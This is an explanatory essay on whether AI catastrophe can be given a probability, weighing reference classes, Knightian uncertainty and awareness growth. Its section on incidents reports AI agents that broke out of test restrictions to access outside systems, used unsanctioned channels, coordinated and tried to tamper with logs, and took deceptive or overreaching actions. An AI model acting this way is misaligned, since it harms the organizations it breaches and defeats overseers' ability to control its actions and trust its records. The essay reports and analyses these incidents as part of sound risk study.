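# Can AI catastrophe be given a probability?

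## What does it mean to say AI catastrophe has no probability?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a global scale. None has happened, but researchers, executives and forecasters still estimate the probability of one, usually calling it P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began as an in-joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay that criticizes such estimates. It became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. Some critics say the numbers are worthless because an event like this has no meaningful probability. That objection has several versions, some much easier to defend than others.

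### The published estimates

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from 0% to 99.99%. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, was at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, at 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, gave no figure but said doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". According to Cosmos Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen puts the probability at 0%. Hinton has little confidence in such estimates, including his own. He told CNN that anybody who makes one "is really just making a wild guess".

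Some of this spread comes from speakers having different events and deadlines in mind, rather than from disagreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's range as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and gives computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate as a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Both estimates cover more than extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as giving more than 10% to AI killing all humans within a decade. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says that in some circles 30% for extinction within five years is not an extreme position. The deadline alone can make a large difference.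 Harford also reports on a project in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, therefore requires anyone who offers a probability to define the event and the time span, and to give the evidence and assumptions behind it. A little arithmetic shows why. Let C be a particular catastrophe and E a permanent loss of humanity's future. Then

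P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The last term includes slow institutional change that permanently takes control away from people without a sudden disaster. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to deaths on a global scale, thinks one in ten such disasters would lead to extinction, and sees no other route to extinction. That person could honestly give their P(doom) as either 20% or 2%.

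Definitions explain only part of the variation in estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows that AI experts who were asked the same question, the chance of extinction within five years, gave answers from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. When the survey asked for a percentage, the median answer was 2%. When it gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The respondents were not specialists, but the result makes Hinton's remark hard to dismiss.

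### What a probability can be

The standard axioms of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. They don't define what a probability is, and they give almost no guidance on where the first probabilities come from. That requires an interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys the candidates, of which three matter most here: frequency, physical chance and credence.

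A frequency is the share of cases in a series that turn out a certain way. Richard von Mises, who held a strict version of the view that probabilities are frequencies, concluded that a single case has no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", however much we know about that person's health. Strictly, the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, because his series are infinite. On this view AI catastrophe has no probability, but the reason is not specific to AI, since it applies equally to one smoker's chance of reaching eighty. Anyone who uses von Mises to reject P(doom) also has to reject the probabilities in their own doctor's prognosis.

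A physical chance is a tendency in a thing or a set-up that exists whether or not anybody knows about it. A radium atom, for example, has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. In this sense, the claim that AI catastrophe has no probability is about the world. Perhaps AI development, which depends on the choices of firms and governments, is not the sort of stable arrangement that has built-in tendencies. Or the future may already be fixed, in which case the only chances are 0 and 1. It is hard to see what observation would decide the matter, and some philosophers make the same complaint about the chances of single events in general.

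A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. Your credence in an event is p if you would either buy or sell, at price p, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so later writers ask only what price a person regards as fair. In this sense, "there is no probability" describes a person's state of mind. She might buy a ticket that pays one dollar in an AI catastrophe at 2 cents, sell one at 30 cents, and refuse to deal at any price in between. She then has an imprecise credence, a range instead of a single number, though someone else may have an exact one.

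Credences have to obey the axioms of probability, or the person who holds them can lose money for certain. Suppose a man gives 10% to extinction but only 5% to "extinction or permanent loss of control". A bettor sells him a $100 ticket on extinction for $10 and buys from him a $100 ticket on the broader event for $5. If extinction comes, both tickets pay and cancel out. If people only lose control permanently, the man owes the bettor $100. If neither happens, neither ticket pays. The man therefore loses at least $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they call credences that avoid it coherent.

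Coherence is a weak requirement that both Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Andreessen's 0% meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an extreme subjectivist lacks an analogue of truth, a standard that would make one coherent set of credences better than another. Some philosophers propose evidential probability as this standard, meaning how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. Detectives seem to have something like this in mind when they ask how strongly the evidence points to a suspect. Other philosophers doubt that any such quantity exists.

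### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

A second set of distinctions concerns how much people know. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for situations in which people know, from calculation or statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

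Knight illustrated the point with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he faces a risk, with a 75% chance of drawing red. Another knows only that the urn contains both colours. He can list the outcomes but cannot justify any probabilities for them, which is now called Knightian uncertainty. Knight conceded that if this man has to bet, he will have to treat the two colours as equally likely. Knight also imagined a gambler who may look into the urn but not count the balls, and who therefore forms an estimate. He thought that most decisions in business and in life rest on estimates of some kind.

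The statistician Peter Walley (1996) considered how to predict the colour of the next marble from a closed bag when we know nothing about its contents. We cannot even list the possible outcomes, which is called unawareness. Treating all outcomes as equally likely fails here because the answer depends on how we list them. Red gets a probability of one half if the list is "red" and "not red", but one third if it is "red", "blue" and "anything else", and nothing about the bag favours either list. Walley required that the answer not depend on the list. His method starts with the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, and narrows it as marbles are drawn.

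AI catastrophe involves both Knightian uncertainty and unawareness. Axios names two broad routes to it, people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. These routes fall under Knightian uncertainty, because we can name them but don't know their probabilities. Any routes we haven't thought of fall under unawareness. Knight mentioned this second possibility in passing, describing occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

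Critics who cite Knight to show that the probability of AI catastrophe cannot be estimated at all are claiming more than he did. Cosmos Institute reads him as holding that risk and uncertainty differ in kind. He did call the theoretical difference between them of the greatest importance, but he also wrote that it is "a matter of degree only", and that in practice there is probably always some basis of comparison.

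### Three claims

"AI catastrophe has no probability" can now stand for any of three claims.

The boldest claim is that no probability exists. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found two speakers who argued that valid probability estimates require prior occurrences and known mechanisms, so assigning a probability to AI doom is invalid. A committed subjectivist rejects this because, if probabilities are degrees of belief, anyone with a degree of belief about AI catastrophe has a probability for it, whether or not one has happened before. Scott Alexander makes a more practical argument in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He says that when good forecasters give something a 17% chance, it happens about 17% of the time, and that people who act on such numbers do better than people who don't. If someone insists that the numbers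 still aren't probabilities, Alexander is happy to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in the same way. He gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

Cosmos Institute answers that a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. That may well be right, but it does not support the first claim, because it accepts that the forecaster has a number and disputes only how reliable that number is. Alexander overreaches when he says that a person with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. That answer works for a two-colour urn but not for the bag. His argument does not need it, because nobody has zero knowledge. As he says himself, everyone knows that most technologies do not destroy the world.

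A more modest claim is that a probability exists but nobody can estimate it. This assumes there is a true value for estimates to match or miss, such as a physical chance or the degree of support the evidence actually gives, just as the urn has a definite ratio of balls before anyone counts them. Hinton seems close to this view. He recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". His figures have also varied, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50% for extinction through loss of control. There is no standard method that would keep anyone's estimates consistent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each figure reflects one person's judgment of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to align with human aims, how well institutions will govern it and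 how it might fail.

Ignorance can also lead to larger errors with small probabilities than with ordinary quantities. titotal points out that someone who has no idea of Tanzania's population can still be sure it is between ten thousand and a billion, but they can't set a similar lower limit on the probability of an unlikely event. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and wants to be humble, so he gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. The scientific figure is closer to 1 in 14,000, so Ed's estimate is about 700 times too high.

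The third claim is that people can make an estimate but cannot justify it to someone who doubts it. Its best-known statement is the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that neither past cases, nor theory, nor forecasters' judgment gives a sceptic good reason to accept any of the figures in the policy debate. They argue that these particular forecasts are unreliable and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of them, but they do not object in principle to giving unique events probabilities.

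This claim can be true even if the other two are false. A person may sincerely hold a credence of 10%, and may even be right to, yet have nothing to say that would persuade someone who holds 0.1%. The claim also explains how Hinton can offer a number and call all such numbers guesses without contradicting himself, as long as he is reporting his own belief and not asking anyone else to adopt it.

The practical consequences differ as well. If no probability exists, trying to improve forecasts is a waste of effort. If one exists but cannot yet be estimated, new evidence might help forecasters estimate it. If the problem is justifying a number, a company might reasonably act on one that a government could not use to defend a law.

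Critics give five reasons for these claims, most of which concern estimating and justifying a probability more than whether there is one. AI catastrophe has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose frequency people could use to estimate its probability. It may happen in ways nobody has thought of. Any model of it may be wrong, and nobody can use the model itself to calculate the probability that it is wrong. AI development may be chaotic, so that differences too small to measure now lead to entirely different outcomes. And the losses from disasters may have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average, in which case a short record of small disasters is a poor guide to the largest ones.

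## Does the lack of a reference class rule out an estimate?

The most familiar way to get a probability is to find the share of similar past cases that turned out badly. No AI catastrophe has happened, so critics say there is nothing to count. But people estimate the chances of everyday events all the time, even though it is hard to choose the right past cases for those too.

### One driver, many accident rates

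Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a driver called Maria will have an accident this year. She is 24, lives in a large city and has driven for six years without an accident. Suppose also that 5% of drivers in her city have an accident in a given year, as do 8% of drivers under 25 and 3% of drivers with six clean years. The reference class problem is that all three frequencies are correct and Maria belongs to all three groups, so the insurer can't tell from the records alone which frequency to use for her.

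An insurer could narrow the class to drivers under 25 in Maria's city with six clean years. Each added detail makes the cases more like Maria but leaves fewer of them. A class that matched her in every detail would contain only Maria, whose outcome for this year isn't known yet. Insurers therefore match only some details. Narayanan and Kapoor also use car insurance as their example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They suggest that the choice of past data might change such an estimate by about 20%, which is good enough for an insurer.

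Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises for every interpretation of probability that gives people any guidance. If Maria's probability of crashing is a physical chance, it depends on whether we mean the tendency of Maria in general to crash or that of Maria at night on a wet road. If it is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that she will crash, it depends on which facts about her we count as evidence and how we describe them.

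Credences seem to avoid the reference class problem, because a strict subjectivist lets Maria's insurer hold any number that is coherent with its other beliefs. Hájek replies that an account this permissive doesn't explain why anyone should rely on the number. If the subjectivist adds that credences ought to respect known frequencies, the insurer again has to choose between 5%, 8% and 3%. Devanesan (2023) likewise argues that a doctor who calls a patient's prognosis a credence still has to decide which objective facts should constrain it.

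Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional. Maria has one probability of crashing given that she is a city driver and another given that she is under 25, and these are correct answers to different questions. He concedes that this leaves open which probability the insurer should act on.

Insurers have an advantage over forecasters of AI catastrophe because they predict many cases rather than one. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistics cannot solve the problem for a single case, but that it becomes milder for someone who predicts many individual cases at once.

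So if the reference class problem meant that AI catastrophe has no probability, Maria's accident would have none either. A critic who objects only to AI estimates has to show that the problem is much worse for AI.

### How far AI is from any past case

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no reference class and that this rules out an estimate. They add that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one clearly correct class. In their view, the accuracy of a forecast depends on how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind past ones. Coin tosses are at one end of this scale, because the next toss works just like earlier ones. Car accidents come next, then geopolitical events, where the choice of class is much less clear, and finally extinction through AI.

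Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has shown how to find reference classes for geopolitical events that look unique. In 2015 many people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, all of which had happened before. He says the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union were also instances of things that had happened before.

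This is a good reply to anyone who says that an unprecedented event has no reference class. Every event, including Maria's next accident, is the first of its kind under one description and belongs to a larger class under another. But the reply does not show that the larger class is informative. Earlier withdrawals from agreements were informative about Greece because those governments weighed costs much as the Greek government did. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the classes people have tried for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, is informative about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

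Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument doesn't support that last step. If similarity is a matter of degree, a distant class is weak evidence, and weak evidence should produce a wide range of estimates rather than none. Past disasters give some evidence of how hard it is to kill every human being, which is one part of the question. But they don't supply a figure that a sceptic would have to accept, which is what matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because they are writing about public policy. They make an exception for asteroids, where physics links the many small impacts on record to the large ones that nobody has seen.

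### Using many classes at once

Someone who cannot choose one reference class could use all the plausible ones and see how much the estimates vary. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the researcher Zachary Freitas-Groff, does this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. Five of his classes give a probability of human extinction. The table shows his figures for a fifty-year period.

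| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and similar threats | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions after earlier inventions that might have seemed dangerous | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
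| AI systems to date | Recorded harms, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0–0.104% | 0.072% |
| Product defects | Recalls and deaths involving cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.29% |

These figures assume that superhuman AI exists, so they leave out whether anyone will build it. They also cover only extinction. Freitas-Groff estimates that AI might come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources, based partly on how much governments and corporations control today. That is not an estimate of permanent loss of control, because people might still direct the AI systems that manage the resources.

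Freitas-Groff considers new species and known extinction threats the two most informative classes, but the average for new species is about 1,200 times the average for known threats. He started with equal weights, reduced them where two measures largely overlapped, and also adjusted them where he thought the intuitive case for one class was strong enough. He gave new species the most weight, known threats the second most, and the rest far less. The weighted average over all the classes is 3.75%.

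That figure depends heavily on the weights. Using only the two main classes and weighting them equally gives about 3.3%. The result falls to 0.7% if known threats get nine tenths of the weight, and to 0.005% if they get all of it.

The method of averaging matters just as much. Freitas-Groff also calculated a geometric mean, which in effect averages orders of magnitude. The geometric mean of 1% and 0.01% is 0.1%, while their ordinary average is about 0.5%. Using the geometric mean with the same classes and weights lowers the overall figure from 3.75% to 0.03%. He concludes that the probability of extinction through AGI by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

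The reference class problem also recurs within each class. For example, the same fossil record gives different figures depending on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If only humans count, the figure is 50%. But chimpanzees and gorillas are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other ape has driven a species to extinction. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

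The class of inventions has a different weakness, because no invention has ever caused human extinction and the count is always zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing any data, which treats rates near 0 and near 1 as more likely than rates in between. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a probability of

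1 / (2n + 2).

Counting nine kinds of threatening invention gives an estimate of 5%, while counting about eighty individual inventions lowers it to 0.6%. So the estimate depends on how many past inventions would have looked dangerous at the time, which Freitas-Groff had to judge himself.

He also asked how high the true rate could be before such a run of luck became very surprising. If each of nine inventions had a 40% chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving all nine would be 0.6⁹, or about 1%. Nine safe inventions are therefore strong evidence only against rates above 40%. Even this evidence may be weaker than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a failure.

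The exercise still has some value. Freitas-Groff describes it as rough, offers the results as a starting point and encourages people to adjust them. The exercise shows that past frequencies can support both a 0.03% and a 4% chance of extinction, and the choice between them would matter a great deal to any government.

### Reference class tennis

The spread in estimates invites the common complaint that this kind of forecasting is "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with the class that suits it. Someone who fears AI points to the extinction of the mammoths. Someone who doesn't points to the many inventions that people survived, and the first person replies that no earlier invention could make plans. Critics say the argument ends up where it would have been if both had simply stated their intuitions.

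Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of frequencies still indicates a reasonable range, and that comparing classes shows what a high or low estimate depends on. For AI, the more someone thinks it resembles the arrival of humans among other animals, the more worried they should be.

His last point is the most convincing. Two people whose estimates are 0.01% and 10% may have nothing useful to say to each other, but if one is comparing AI to asteroids and the other is comparing it to what happened to the mammoths, they can argue about which comparison is better. Freitas-Groff himself suspects that the known threats give too low a figure. The reason comes from thinking about causes rather than from any frequency. Killing every human by accident is difficult, and a system that pursues goals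 could do it more easily than an asteroid could.

Freitas-Groff's claim about a reasonable range is weaker. The range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, covers the reference classes he thought of and the ways he combined them. It is not a statistical interval with a known chance of containing the truth, and the right answer could lie outside it if every class lacks some feature that matters. He relies on psychologists' evidence that forecasters do better when they start from past frequencies, but that evidence comes from questions whose answers later became known.

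### Incidents as precursors

Smaller incidents involving AI now provide a reference class. During 2026, AI developers reported several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, violated restrictions in the real world. These cases resemble a loss of control much more closely than mammoths or car recalls do. They can also be counted, though the count has its own reference class problem.

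In July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

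Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower, because the second search included a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work. Neither figure is the true rate of such behaviour. The four incidents also aren't independent, since they all happened in tests that were built by the same partner and had the same faulty connection.

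It is also not always clear what counts as one incident. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research reported on a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned channel. A tally could record this as one incident or as 1,200. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added four categories of milder behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data. The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. Including them raises the total but lowers the average severity.

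Companies could count these incidents more reliably. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and, The Decoder reports, wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. If companies searched the same way every year, a rising number of incidents per task would be evidence that agents were breaking restrictions more often. The incidents already recorded show that such behaviour occurs outside artificial demonstrations, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted a few years ago. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that past cases provide no evidence about losing control of AI, though these systems were not superintelligent and the loss of control was brief.

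The details of incidents can be more informative than their number. In its four cases, Anthropic found that the models pursued nothing beyond the exercise they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. They never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. These differences from a catastrophe would be reassuring if they held everywhere, but Greenblatt reports that agents in the Hugging Face case coordinated over several days and tried to tamper with logs. Those agents were still trying to cheat on a test, which is far from seeking power. In June, before that case, METR (2026) wrote that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, but that it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

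A count of incidents alone can't give the probability of catastrophe, because that also requires knowing what share of incidents become catastrophes. Insurers can use minor car accidents to predict serious ones because they have records of both, but for AI there are records only of incidents short of catastrophe. Suppose investigators had confirmed sixty incidents and no catastrophe. If each incident had carried a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that none did would be about 5%. Sixty incidents without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against a risk above 5% per incident, but they hardly help distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in a billion. They are even weaker evidence about future systems with greater abilities.

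Freitas-Groff ran into the same difficulty with older data when he tried to extrapolate from deaths in a database of AI incidents to the death of everyone on Earth. The database had at most a few dozen fatal cases, and none of the curves he tried passed a statistical test of fit. Some curves gave a probability of extinction of zero and others about 1 in 1,000 over fifty years. He called this reference class uninformative about extinction. The incidents of 2026 don't change that, because they add cases of rule-breaking but no range of death tolls to extrapolate from.

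Incidents can change a credence that somebody already holds. Suppose a person thinks that incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Learning of them should then raise a credence of 1% to about 2%, and one of 10% to about 18%. Someone who expects early failures to prompt repairs might put the ratio at one and leave their credence unchanged. We can't tell from the records which ratio is right.

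### What is left of the objection

AI catastrophe still has a probability even though it lacks a good reference class. Maria's having an accident and Greece's leaving the euro each fit several possible classes, yet each had a probability. Some estimates are also better than others, since one person can have better reasons than another for preferring asteroids to mammoths as a comparison.

The lack of a reference class does rule out presenting a single frequency as the answer, whether the number is reassuring or alarming. The safety of past inventions doesn't justify Andreessen's 0%, because a run of safe inventions is compatible with a considerable risk from the next. Past cases don't support Yampolskiy's 99.99% either, since even the fate of the megafauna, counting humans as the only intelligent species, gives 50% for species and 67% for genera, the broader groups to which species belong.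 Both men need an argument about how AI differs from everything in the record, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should ask for that argument before acting on either number.

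## Can outcomes nobody has thought of be given a probability?

Forecasters who lack a good reference class often list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, give each one a probability and add up the results. The total leaves out any route that nobody has thought of. Forecasters could add some probability for the missing routes, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a reason to choose one number over another.

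### Why the list has to be complete

Bayesians hold that a rational person keeps her credences coherent and revises them by a rule called conditionalisation. When you learn that E is true, your new credence in a hypothesis H should be

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

The likelihood, P(E given H), is the probability you would have given to E if you had known that H was true.

Suppose an analyst called Nadia asks how AI would cause a catastrophe if it did cause one. She thinks of three routes, which she treats as mutually exclusive, and gives a credence of 0.5 to people using AI to make a weapon, 0.3 to AI systems seizing control, and 0.2 to AI systems starting a war by mistake. A colleague then suggests that people might hand over decisions to AI systems a few at a time until they can't take them back. Nadia's credences already add up to 1. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't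 thought of that*, points out that a strict Bayesian would therefore have to give the new route a credence of 0. No evidence could raise it, because conditionalisation multiplies the old credence by some factor, and the result would still be 0.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call this kind of change growth by expansion, because a person adds a new possibility to the list. In growth by refinement, a person notices a new distinction within the possibilities already on it. Nadia might realise that the AI systems that seize control could be copies of one model or different models working together. Refinement looks easier to handle, since she can split her original 0.3 between the two versions.

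### The catch-all

Nadia could have left room for new routes by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis "something not on my list". When she thought of a new route, she would take its credence from the catch-all. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the idea in 1970, but de Canson (2024) reports in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that nearly everyone who writes about catch-alls considers them defective.

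One complaint is that Nadia has no principled way to choose a starting credence for the catch-all. She can compare weapons with accidental war by thinking about who might cause each and what would stop them. She can't do anything similar for the catch-all, so starting it at 1% seems as arbitrary as starting it at 50%.

The other complaint is that we can't assign a likelihood to evidence under a hypothesis we haven't thought of. Suppose Nadia, who is studying an AI system, gives probability 0.4 to the system sharing its developers' aims, 0.4 to its aims conflicting with theirs, and 0.2 to something she hasn't thought of. The system then obeys an order to shut down. She thinks the chance of this was 0.9 if it shares their aims and 0.3 if its aims conflict with theirs, but she can't say what the chance was if the truth is something she hasn't thought of. Her credence in shared aims rises to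 0.75 if that chance was 0, but only to 0.53 if it was 1.

Nadia can still compare the two hypotheses she has. Shared aims are now three times as probable as conflicting ones, whatever the missing likelihood is. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, two of the philosophers de Canson discusses, therefore suggest giving the catch-all an indefinite credence or none at all. Nadia could then rank the hypotheses on her list but could not say how probable any of them was, which would be a large concession for anyone who wants to state a P(doom).

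Romanovskiy also reports an objection from the philosopher John Earman that each discovery uses up part of the reserve. If Nadia sets aside 0.2 and each new route takes half of what is left, five discoveries reduce the reserve to about 0.006, even though five surprises in a row seem like a reason to expect more.

De Canson thinks the case against catch-alls fails, mainly because we can know useful things about a possibility without knowing what it is. She imagines someone who is about to unwrap a book, has never heard of short stories, and can think only of novels and poems. If the friend who chose the book loves experimental literature, this person can reasonably expect "something else". A physicist who knows how many theories people have abandoned may likewise expect the true theory to be one that nobody has formulated.

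She adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to judge. Someone with no training in physics who is told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither any better than "something else". Orthodox Bayesians also need the catch-all, because anyone who has a credence in a claim must also have one in its negation. De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement. On her view, Nadia's "something else" already included the gradual handover of decisions, and Nadia's colleague only helped her distinguish it from the other possibilities.

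This is a good answer to anyone who says that unimagined outcomes cannot have a probability, but it is less help in estimating one. The person with the book can draw on what they know of the giver's tastes, and physicists can draw on a long record of discarded theories. Inventions have done harm that nobody listed beforehand, but there is no record of how often such harm kills people on a global scale. De Canson accepts that some catch-alls are harder to judge than others, and says that imprecise credences deserve a closer look for this purpose.

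### Do the old credences keep their ratios?

Nadia also has to decide what the new route does to her credences in the old ones. The best-known rule is that their ratios should stay the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who proposed it, call it reverse Bayesianism. If Nadia gives 0.2 to the gradual handover, the three old routes have to share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions:

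- weapon: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- seizure of control: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- accidental war: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The rule is attractive because the mere existence of a fourth route doesn't seem to favour any of the other three.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of those you had already considered. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and this change is not irrational. Similarly, Einstein's special theory of relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in rival claims about the speed of light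 that they had already considered.

Refinement can have this effect too. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that its language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You now think a thriller is more likely than you did before, although you have thought of no new genre. Similarly, once Nadia considers people handing over decisions to AI, she may notice that this would also make it easier for AI systems to seize control, and so raise the probability of that route relative to weapons.

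A defender of the rule could say that in these cases the list of possibilities first grows while the ratios stay fixed, and a separate act of learning then changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that separating the two steps is artificial, because nothing would prompt the second. They think the rule holds when the new possibility has no bearing on how two old ones compare, and that no general rule covers the other cases.

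For P(doom), it matters more whether thinking of a new route to catastrophe should raise the overall probability of catastrophe. Two examples in Mahtani (2020), *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, show why this is hard to settle. In the first, you are staying in a flat with a landlord and, as far as you know, one tenant. You hear singing in the shower and think each is equally likely to be the singer. If it then occurs to you that there may be a second tenant, you should become more confident that the singer is a tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. Learning that some coins show Stonehenge instead should not make you more confident of tails. The two cases have the same formal structure, so no rule based only on that structure can get both right.

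Suppose Nadia's credence in an AI catastrophe is 10%. If she reached it by adding 5%, 3% and 2% for her three routes, she is like the listener in the flat, and a new route should raise the total. If the ratio of each old route's probability to the probability of no catastrophe stays the same, and the new route makes up a fifth of the whole risk, the total rises to about 12.2%. But she may have taken the 10% from somewhere else, such as a reference class of comparable disasters. Then she is like the person watching the coin, and the new route only accounts for a share of the same 10%. An overlooked route is therefore a good objection mainly to estimates of P(doom) made by adding up routes.

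### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Karl Popper gave a more general argument against forecasts of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific methods. He held that predicting new knowledge is logically impossible, because anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will first discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

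The physicist David Deutsch uses the argument against predictions of doom in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction from prophecy, by which he means claiming to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has yet created. He points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, and so did not consider them unlikely.

Popper and Deutsch's argument seems to apply to AI catastrophe, because whether one happens depends partly on future discoveries about how to build more capable systems, control them and defend against them. The argument is a good reason to distrust any detailed forecast of the next thirty years. It also counts against extreme estimates in both directions, because unforeseeable discoveries include safeguards as well as weapons. Yampolskiy can justify his 99.99% only if he is confident that no future discovery will prevent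 a catastrophe, and Andreessen's 0% requires similar confidence that none will cause one.

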